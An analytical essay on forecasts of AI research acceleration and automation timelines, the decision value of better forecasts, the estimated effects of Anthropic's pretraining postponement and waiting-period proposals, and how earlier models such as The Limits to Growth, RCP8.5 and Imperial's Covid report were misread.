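The evidence also depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 alongside a model called Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Those unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. Someone who saw only the public models could argue this, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

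METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Team members still disagreed after seeing the evidence, though most who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but less sure how much was due to AI, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of their conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

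Lifland and colleagues turned these estimates into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x. A simple way to get about the same number is to give AI 80% of the extra speed:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The answer changes considerably with both inputs. METR thought that AI probably accounted for a majority of the acceleration but was very unsure of the share, so the table also shows 50%:

| Overall acceleration | AI's share is 50% | AI's share is 80% |
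|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1x | 1.05x | 1.08x |
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.7x |
| 2.9x | 1.95x | 2.5x |

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November. An acceleration of 1.2x or 1.3x would have been much less surprising, and is about what Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi. So the model's prediction may have been badly wrong or hardly wrong at all, depending on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted.

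### Explaining the miss

Lifland and colleagues assumed METR's central estimate was correct and asked why their model had made it so unlikely. They considered both wrong inputs and wrong equations as possible explanations. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

An incorrect input could be the cause. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated that coding uplift was then 2x, and research speeds up by much less than researchers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives three estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Its author guessed about 5x and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8x. Anthropic had said it would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40x.

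If researchers must work 8x faster to double the speed of progress, and the relationship is a simple power law, progress speeds up by the cube root of the researchers' speedup. A 2x uplift then speeds up progress by only about 1.26x, and a 1.7x acceleration requires an uplift of 1.7³, or about 4.9x. On this rough calculation, the equations could be sound and Kokotajlo's estimate of present uplift could be too low. Anthropic's 40x looks hardest to reconcile with a doubling of progress, since even its own employees reported only 12x, in answers that METR considered very weak evidence.

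The equations may be wrong too. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour leads to more research, and more research leads to better AI. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must now think at least one link is stronger than they had assumed.

Davidson changed his mind most about the first link, because a moderate improvement in AI had recently produced a large increase in useful labour. He changed it less about the second. The pace of progress had roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments holding it back, which rules out the strongest claims about such shortages. But a shortage could still appear later, which he had always found more plausible. On the third link, he thought some of the recent speed-up had come from progress getting easier,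 as it did when companies expanded reinforcement learning.

He therefore expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. The evidence from 2026 is much more useful for judging the models' timelines than their takeoff predictions, because takeoff depends on what happens after AI no longer needs human researchers.

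### New dates from an unlikely event

Lifland and colleagues then produced new dates for SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---:|
| Model runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model of Davidson's | Some time in 2027 |
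| Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for uplift per index point come from different assumptions about the past. The method gives December if the employees' reports are accurate, and July if AI automated almost nothing a year earlier, which would mean the whole speed-up happened within that year. Davidson's toy model assumes that software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress, which he considers far from inevitable.

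The February date deserves the least weight. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This finding doesn't strictly contradict the runs, because an AI could have good taste and still need to work with people, but it is a reason to doubt that they describe Anthropic as it was.

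The other methods avoid this problem and still mostly give 2027. But they aren't very independent, since nearly all of them depend on what one company reported about a single year. If Anthropic's recent pace is a temporary jump, most of these dates will be too early.

Other forecasters drew similar conclusions from the same report. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland had expected SAR in about 2030 but now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, so his median moved about three years earlier in three months. The early end of his forecast, which had been steady between December and August, must also have moved earlier, because he had given AC, an easier milestone than SAR, a 10% chance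 of arriving by June 2027.

### A dissent about the size of the change

thezvi agreed that people should expect AI sooner but thought some were overreacting. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slowed development down and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked.

This disagreement may amount to only 10 or 20 percentage points, since Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research in 2027 was slightly more likely than not. What happens in 2027 will therefore provide little evidence of whose forecast was better. thezvi criticized the size of the revisions more sharply. He thought anyone whose forecast moved by years in November should have moved it earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x about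 six weeks before METR's report.

He has a point, because a forecaster shouldn't wait for an official report to react to facts that are already public. But the facts were less clear than he suggests. Anthropic intends to take stronger security precautions when progress reaches a threshold of two years' worth in one year. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in August it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR later concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. But the AI Futures Project made its forecast in August, when an outsider who took Anthropic's report seriously had reason to stay cautious.

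### How other forecasters did

The modellers weren't alone in expecting slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
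|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
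| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd's own benchmark forecasts were also too low, though higher than most. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd reckons that anyone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

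The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

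In his December forecast, Kokotajlo said that fourfold revenue growth during 2026 would make him expect AI sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Two of the three had passed three times that amount by July.

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, because progress has run at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted, which is closer than most others came. That is a success for a scenario many people had dismissed as far too fast. But many of the questions depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd says nobody could tell in early 2025, and that he often guessed about halfway between that trend and the older one. The faster trend did last, so a forecaster who always expects things to happen soon would also have scored well.

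Some things moved faster than forecasters expected, but most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by now. A model that converts AI's abilities directly into economic change would have predicted these effects less accurately than benchmark results.

### Direction, pace, calibration and dates

The modellers correctly predicted the direction of change. AI got much better at coding and began to speed up AI research, and revenue kept growing several-fold a year. This is modest evidence for the models, because extending existing trends would have given the same predictions.

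The models have predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than most other forecasters, though unevenly. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress overall than has occurred. The group built its redesigned model partly to correct this, but that model appears to have underestimated the acceleration of research.

Calibration is much harder to judge. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his stated ranges, and two were much too low. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right 26% of the time. The AI Futures Project's 4% event is also hard to interpret. A forecaster who makes 25 independent statements, each with a 4% chance of being wrong, has a 64% chance of being wrong at least once. But the acceleration of research is the central quantity in the project's model, so being wrong about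 it matters more than being wrong about a minor output.

The predicted dates for AC, SAR and superintelligence remain untested. A good record of predicting the pace of progress supports those dates only if the thresholds are right, and the modellers rely most on guesses when setting the thresholds.

### Two readings of the revisions

Large revisions can be a sign of good forecasting. The AI Futures Project published its reasons each time, moved its dates in both directions and said in December 2025 what would change its mind. Several of those things then happened. Because the group had published a distribution, readers could see in November how surprising the new evidence was. A commentator without a model could more easily have claimed to have expected it.

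Changes to a forecast date can also be a sign that the model constrains the date very little. The largest change before November 2026 came mostly from rewriting the model, with little new evidence. One of the April changes revised Kokotajlo's guess at the time horizon an AC would need. If choices like these can move a date by years, the date depends heavily on the modeller's judgement.

There is a rough way to check whether a forecaster changes their mind too much. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of *p* and revises it until the outcome is known. If each revision is a sensible response to new evidence, nobody can predict its direction in advance. The squares of all the changes, including the last one to 0 or 100%, should then add up on average to:

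*p* × (1 − *p*)

Someone who starts at 45% should therefore expect a total of about 0.25. Suppose they drop to 20% and then rise to 55%. Those two changes add up to about 0.19 (0.25² + 0.35²). The outcome will add another 0.20 if the event happens or 0.30 if it doesn't, for a total of 0.39 or 0.49. Either total is between 1.5 and 2 times what was expected, which suggests that at least one of the revisions was too large.

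Kokotajlo's forecasts of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2027 moved in roughly this way. In early 2025 his median was 2028, so he put the chance a little under half. By early 2026 it was between 10 and 27%, and in November his group gave 35 to 65%. One path can't prove much, since a good forecaster will sometimes meet a run of surprising evidence. But it fits the group's conclusion that most of the first change came from revising the model, not from events in the world.

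The complaint that the model constrains little fits November 2026 less well. The model gave a fairly sharp prediction of how much AI would be speeding up research three months later, and if METR is right, that prediction was wrong. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo could use the same model and hold medians for AC more than two years apart. The model's predictions are much more definite for the next few months than for the arrival of AC, so its short-range predictions are most worth publishing and checking.

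## When a better forecast would change the best plan

Better forecasts of AC would take a lot of work, which is worth doing only if the new date would change somebody's decision. Someone who would study medicine whether AC arrives in 2028 or 2038 doesn't need to know which it will be.

An invented example shows when the date does matter. A funder has to choose one plan for all its researchers. Short-term work, such as testing the AI systems that companies already have, does the most good if powerful AI arrives early. Long-term work, such as founding a new research field, does the most good if it arrives late. In the mixture, each researcher divides their time between the two. The payoffs measure how much good each plan does:

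| Plan | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short-term work | 10 | 3 |
| Long-term work | 1 | 12 |
| Mixture | 6 | 8 |

### What a forecast is worth

If *p* is the probability that AI arrives early, the expected payoffs are:

- short-term work: 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 7*p*
- long-term work: 1*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 − 11*p*
- mixture: 6*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 2*p*

The mixture is the best plan only when *p*, the chance of early arrival, is between 4/9 and 5/9, or about 44% and 56%. Long-term work is best below that range, and short-term work is best above it. The funder therefore doesn't need an exact probability. Two forecasters who put the chance at 60% and 95% should both recommend short-term work.

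Some real disagreements would change the plan. Suppose "early" means that AC arrives by April 2030. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of that at 90%, while Lifland put it slightly above 50%. With these payoffs, Kokotajlo should choose short-term work and Lifland should choose the mixture.

The funder could also ignore probabilities and compare the plans by their regret:

| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
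|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-term work | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Long-term work | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixture | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixture has the smallest worst-case regret, so a funder who wants to avoid a large mistake would choose it. A funder who maximises expected payoff would also choose it at even odds.

Suppose the funder could find out for certain when AI will arrive. If early and late arrival are equally likely, its expected payoff would be 11, the average of 10 for early arrival and 12 for late. Without that knowledge, its best plan is the mixture, with an expected payoff of 7, so the knowledge is worth 4. If the chance of early arrival is 90%, the expected payoff is 10.2 with the knowledge and 9.3 from short-term work without it, so the knowledge is worth only 0.9.

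A real forecast is worth less than perfect foresight, and is often worth nothing. Suppose the funder starts at 50% and can pay for a study that will move its estimate to either 45% or 55%. The mixture is still the best plan either way, so the study has no value for this decision. A study equally likely to move the estimate to 30% or 70% is worth 1.3, because the funder would choose long-term work in one case and short-term work in the other, raising the average expected payoff from 7 to 8.3.

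The study also has to finish before the funder commits its money. This matters for governments because if a law takes three years to pass and enforce, politicians have to start on it long before the best evidence arrives.

### A compromise that is never the best bet

The mixture looks good in this example because dividing researchers' time does little harm to their work. If people who do both kinds of work did neither very well, the mixture's payoff might be only 4 if AI arrives early and 5 if it arrives late. Its expected payoff would then be 5 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of early arrival. Short-term work would be better than the mixture when *p* is above 25%, and long-term work would be better when *p* is below 70%. At least one of them would therefore be better at every probability, and both would be better between 25% and 70%.

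The mixture still has the smallest worst-case regret. It falls short of the best plan by 6 if AI arrives early and by 7 if it arrives late, while the other two plans can each fall short by 9. A planner who minimises worst-case regret would therefore choose the mixture, even though it never has the highest expected payoff.

Planners who use probabilities have an argument against the mixture that should concern even someone with no idea when AI will arrive. If the funder tossed a fair coin to choose between short-term and long-term work, its average result would be 5.5 if AI arrived early and 7.5 if it arrived late. Each average is higher than the mixture's result in the same case.

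Instead of tossing a coin, the funder could put half its researchers on short-term work and half on long-term work. If the researchers' payoffs add up, it would be certain to get 5.5 under one timeline and 7.5 under the other, with a regret of 4.5 in both cases. A field can therefore hedge by dividing its people, even if each person should specialise.

One person choosing a career can't do this. They can toss the coin only once, which commits them to one extreme and a possible regret of 9. The mixture always yields at least 4, while short-term work may yield only 3 and long-term work only 1.

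Planners who seek robustness also distrust the probability estimate. Someone who estimates a 60% chance of early arrival should choose short-term work, but if the right figure is below 25%, the mixture would have been better. A planner who uses probabilities will reply that the 60% should already reflect such doubts. If the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, short-term work is still the better bet. But this reply assumes that people can say how likely their estimate is to be wrong in each direction, which they may not be able to do under deep uncertainty.

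The mixture can also appeal to a committee whose members disagree. If one member puts the chance of early arrival at 20% and another puts it at 80%, each ranks the mixture second and the other's favourite last, so they might agree on the mixture. But both would expect a higher payoff from dividing the researchers into two groups.

Minimising the worst regret also has the odd feature that a plan the funder rejects can change its choice between the others. In the original example, where the mixture pays 6 or 8, suppose someone proposes a crash programme that pays 16 if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late. Its largest regret is 12, so the funder rejects it. But its high payoff raises the mixture's largest regret from 4 to 10, while that of short-term work stays at 9, so the funder switches from the mixture to short-term work. Maximising the expected payoff never leads to this kind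 of switch.

A cautious plan may appeal partly because the table understates how bad some outcomes are. If being unprepared for early AI would be a disaster, long-term work should score much less than 1 in that case. Suppose it scores −10, and short-term work scores 0 if AI arrives late. The weaker mixture then has the highest expected payoff when the chance of early arrival is between 33% and 45%. People who favour caution for this reason can still use probabilities, but they have to say how bad they think the disaster would be.

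Robust decision making involves more than minimising the worst regret. Its last step brings probabilities back in, which would show that the weaker mixture is never the best bet. Someone who follows the whole procedure may therefore make choices closer to those of a planner who uses probabilities than the word "robust" suggests.

### Whether enough is already known

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in April 2025 that people already knew enough about timelines to act. She thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years. She wanted an indefinite pause in developing the most powerful AI, lasting until it was safe to continue, and thought most new forecasts had no bearing on this. In her view, a plan that changed with every update was probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

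Elmore had seen people abandon projects that might not have their greatest effect until 2029, and spend months looking for faster projects that turned out to be worse. They seemed to think that work counted only if they finished it before the median forecast date for AI's arrival. But a long project may do some good before that date, and a median forecast leaves a 50% chance that AI will arrive later. Elmore accepted that a good timeline estimate could be worth making, but she thought people spent far too much time discussing small changes to it.

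Her argument assumes that one plan does well no matter when AI arrives. Suppose the funder in the original example had a fourth plan worth 9 whether AI arrived early or late. It would be the best plan whenever the chance of early arrival was between 27% and 86%, so most new forecasts wouldn't change the funder's choice. At even odds, perfect foresight would be worth 2 instead of 4. If the fourth plan were worth 12 in either case, no forecast could lead to a better choice.

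A pause may not have payoffs like these. If dangerous AI is decades away, pausing now could deprive people of many years of benefits. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) adds that pausing too early would stop progress when safety efforts achieve relatively little and would keep people from learning when the critical period will begin. Pausing and then resuming before that period might even shorten it. The essay argues instead for limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

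Elmore's proposal partly avoids the last problem, because she wants the pause to continue until AI is safe. But its benefits then depend on whether governments would keep it going that long, which people would also have to forecast. Her judgement that the danger is "too close" is itself a rough timeline. It may be precise enough for her decision, but people who expect slower progress, or who think a pause would have greater downsides, could reasonably want better evidence.

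Some people may want evidence about takeoff more than about when human-level AI will arrive. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about extinction already expect artificial general intelligence soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She suggests asking how many years of progress at the old human pace, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, would fit into a calendar year once AI did all the intellectual work. People who answer "two" may want very different policies from those who answer "fifty", even if they agree on when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

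By late November 2026, thezvi had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. If he is right, every plan in the table does badly when AI arrives early, and people should try to delay it. A better forecast might then be more useful for deciding when to slow AI down than for choosing between short-term and long-term work.

### When to start slowing down

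The AI Futures Project faced this decision in August 2026, when it proposed ways for the US government to slow the development of the most powerful AI. *How to pace the US frontier* says the group's members disagreed about whether to slow development sharply straight away, partly because they expected AC at different times. Some thought an immediate, sharp slowdown would clearly do more good than harm on average, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly good.

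They all agreed that the government should immediately try a moderate slowdown, to learn how to manage a bigger one. They were also confident that a sharp slowdown should begin by roughly the time AC arrived. Better forecasts would therefore mainly help them decide whether to slow down sharply now.

A rule that starts at AC still has risks. The AI Futures Project pointed out that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that AC had arrived, or the government might change its mind while it waited. Starting earlier avoids these problems but adds more time before AC than after it, which is a disadvantage if most of the danger comes later.

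Some policies require less agreement about the future. One of the group's proposals would let companies use an AI system for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. This rule would make little difference if AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old system would be nearly as good as a new one, but it would hold companies back much more if takeoff is fast. Someone who doubts that takeoff will be fast could accept the rule as a precaution, since they would expect it to restrict companies very little.

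The group compared these proposals by using its model to estimate how much each would slow AI down. Anthropic soon gave the group a real decision to apply the model to.

### How six weeks became two or three days

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next major model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei considered the delay substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

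Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggested the postponement would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, assuming that Anthropic's research and development continues in the meantime. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

This assumption explains much of the difference. During the six weeks, researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, then use those improvements when pretraining begins. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to lead to rapid progress later. The limit has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it, and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been without the limit. A short postponement with a planned end, during which research continues, comes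 close to meeting both conditions.

What the company loses is the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. A calculation much simpler than the group's model gives a sense of how small this loss could be. Suppose the new model would speed up research by a fraction *g*, compared with the models the company already has, and is just as good when it arrives late. The delay to later milestones, in days, is then:

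42 × *g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

| Extra research speed from the new model | Delay |
|---:|---:|
| 6% | 2.4 days |
| 20% | 7 days |
| 50% | 14 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

A new model that made research 6% faster would produce a delay close to Lifland's estimate. For the delay to reach two weeks, the model would have to make research 50% faster. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that AI as a whole sped up research 1.7-fold in November, so a single new model would have to raise that to more than 2.5-fold. That would be a very large jump, though perhaps possible if takeoff is about to begin.

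According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that continuing smaller-scale research would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Lifland's estimate implies a larger share, about 93 to 95%. The two may mean different delays, since Anthropic's next model could come out weeks late without much effect on when some later model becomes dangerous.

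The estimate may also leave out other effects of the same decision. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety projects. If fewer people work on making AI more capable, progress should slow by more than it would from postponing the training run alone. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and better security makes each day of delay more valuable.

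Outsiders can't check how long the delay was. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins.

### A wait that repeats

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. These waits are much more effective than the six-week postponement in the AI Futures Project's modelling because companies would repeat them during takeoff:

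| Policy | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---:|
| One six-week postponement of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | SAR | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | SAR | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland described the figures for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions. They also depend on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

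Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest takeoff model to look further ahead and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These results fit Lifland's well, but they come from the same group's model, so they aren't independent confirmation.

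A calculation by hand gives a rough upper limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI goes through six more generations once it begins to improve itself. If research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add up to 84 days. The simulation's 37 days is less than half of that, which makes sense if research continues during the waits.

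These estimates can matter to a decision even if they are quite inaccurate. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide even one extra year only if the 126-day estimate were too low by a factor of almost three. Lifland wanted a longer wait. He thought that getting the risk very low would take many years and probably an international agreement, a claim the model can't test.

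### When errors cancel

An estimated delay can vary much less than the dates used to calculate it, as it did for the policy that made uplift double more slowly. So it may be reasonable to use the group's model to estimate a delay of two or three days, even though its forecasters have given medians for AC that are more than two years apart.

Modellers can estimate a delay by running the same inputs twice, once with the policy and once without. Whether an error cancels depends on how it affects the two runs:

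- If the model puts both dates a year too early, the error cancels completely.
- If everything takes twice as long as the model predicts, the delay doubles too. Two or three days would become four to six, which is still very little.
- If the model is wrong about what the policy changes, the error may not cancel at all.

For the six-week postponement, the last kind of error would be misjudging how much the new model helps researchers or how easily the company can catch up. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that the delay is much shorter than six weeks, but weak evidence that it is two days rather than seven.

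The ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than the individual numbers. If new models speed up research more than the group expects, both the six-week postponement and the repeated waits become more effective. The ranking could still change if companies got around the waits, for example by making many small improvements to a model and disputing which of them counted as a new model.

Models with different equations can give very different estimates of how long a policy would delay AC. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of computing power. If AC were four doublings of the time horizon away and each doubling took five months, a policy that halved the growth of computing power would move AC from 20 months away to 40. But the model assumes that software alone can't drive a takeoff, which its authors acknowledge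 is contestable. If AI can improve its own software quickly enough, progress may continue with little extra computing power, and the same policy would gain much less time. Running the model with and without the policy wouldn't reveal this, because both runs would contain the same mistake.

People's reactions can also prevent errors from cancelling. Many Americans worry that slowing US companies would let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If US companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. A planner could expect this without knowing when either country will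 reach AC.

That reasoning works for a delay in releasing models because both sides slow down together. It works less well if the US limits its companies' computing power, since Chinese companies could keep using their own chips. ChinaTalk expects the US to lose part of its lead in that case, but probably not all of it.

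## How officials and the public have read such models

Modellers have to predict how their readers will respond, much as a planner estimating how far an American slowdown would set back China has to predict how people in China would respond. Officials, journalists and voters respond to what they think a model predicts, which can be quite different from what its authors claimed. This happened with well-known models of the world economy, the climate and an epidemic before it happened with *AI 2027*.

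### Twelve runs and one prophecy

In 1972 a group at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international association of business people, scientists and officials. The group's computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. The group ran it under 12 sets of assumptions. If past trends continued, resources ran short and growth ended in collapse, but stabilising population and industry early enough prevented this. *The Limits to Growth* said that the curves showed patterns of behaviour, such as growth followed by collapse, and weren't exact predictions for particular years.

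Many readers took *The Limits to Growth* as a prophecy anyway. Critics later mocked it for supposedly predicting that oil would run out by 1992. Ugo Bardi, who defends the study in *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011), traces such claims to a table of reserves. In the table, known oil reserves would last 20 years if consumption kept growing exponentially, and 50 years if reserves were five times as large. Both figures were projections, and the book didn't claim that all the oil had been found.

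Economists also criticized the model as a forecast. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, report that William Nordhaus dismissed its results as numerology because nobody had fitted the equations to economic data. Jay Forrester, whose earlier work had inspired the model, replied that its purpose was to explore how policies affect feedback, not to forecast particular values. Another critic complained that starting the model in 1850 moved the collapse by 20 years. Defenders answered that anyone who changes the starting year must also adjust the other inputs. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a similar answer when a critic started their model at 15 nanoseconds.

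Later researchers compared the curves with data anyway. In 2008 Graham Turner found that the world from 1970 to 2000 had stayed close to the run in which past trends continued. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used data up to 2020 and found that two other runs fitted best. One assumed twice the resources and ended in a severe collapse caused by pollution. The other added very rapid technological progress and ended in a decline without a collapse. Half a century of data therefore couldn't show which of these two futures the world was heading towards.

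Guliyeva and colleagues treat the good fits as an answer to the early critics. This is hard to reconcile with Forrester's defence that the curves were never forecasts, because in that case a good match with events doesn't vindicate them. Anyone who counts a good match in the curves' favour must also count a bad one against them.

Modellers who make no forecast may still convey a message through their choice of scenarios. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that every growth-based path in the original study, capitalist or socialist, led to collapse, and that only stabilising population, industry and pollution together avoided it. The paper doesn't suggest that the MIT group intended a political message, but the study's design did give readers a basis for concluding that growth had to stop.

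### A high pathway called business as usual

Before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013–14 report, researchers agreed on four standard pathways for greenhouse gases so that they could compare results from different climate models. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2100. Its developers assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. RCP8.5 was near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy, and its developers gave it no probability.

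Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, described how scientists, policymakers and journalists came to treat RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway, as the likely result of no further climate action. The pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while the policies of the time were expected to lead to around 3°C. Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to label it an unlikely worst case and to use more plausible pathways as well.

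The pathway assumed no climate policy, so it was easy to mistake for a forecast of what would probably happen without one. Its developers gave no probabilities, which left readers to supply their own.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the continued use of RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, and thought it was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. But close agreement over 15 years is little evidence about how much coal people will burn in 2090. An engineer can still have a good reason to test a flood barrier against an unlikely worst case, but it is a mistake to report the resulting damage as what people should expect.

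### Half a million deaths

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, a study of how to limit deaths from Covid-19. It estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour. The team called this situation unlikely in the same paragraph. The team also estimated that moderate measures could halve deaths, and that much stricter ones could reduce them further if kept in place until a vaccine arrived.

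Britain went into lockdown a week later. On 25 March Ferguson told members of parliament that, with the new measures, deaths might stay below 20,000. Some commentators reported that he had drastically cut his forecast, but the two numbers were for different policies. He answered that he hadn't changed his estimate of how deadly the virus was.

The lower number was badly wrong, since more than 20,000 people had died in British hospitals within about a month. Nobody can check the 510,000 in the same way, because it assumed that people wouldn't react to the epidemic, and they did. Researchers can instead run the model with the measures that the government actually took. Rice, Wynne and colleagues did this in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well if each infected person had initially infected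 about 3.5 others, rather than the 2.4 that Ferguson's team used as its main estimate. This somewhat supports the equations, though Rice and his colleagues could choose the better input only after seeing the data.

Ferguson's team put the condition, an unmitigated epidemic, in the same sentence as the number. Many readers remembered only the number.

### A caveat in the first footnote

*AI 2027* put its most important caveat in a footnote. On the front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess at what superhuman AI might look like. The footnote to that sentence explained that the scenario was close to their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. A reader who didn't open it could easily miss that the team thought AI would probably take longer than the title suggested.

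Scott Alexander was more open about this on the day of publication, subtitling his Astral Codex Ten announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, and that they had kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying.

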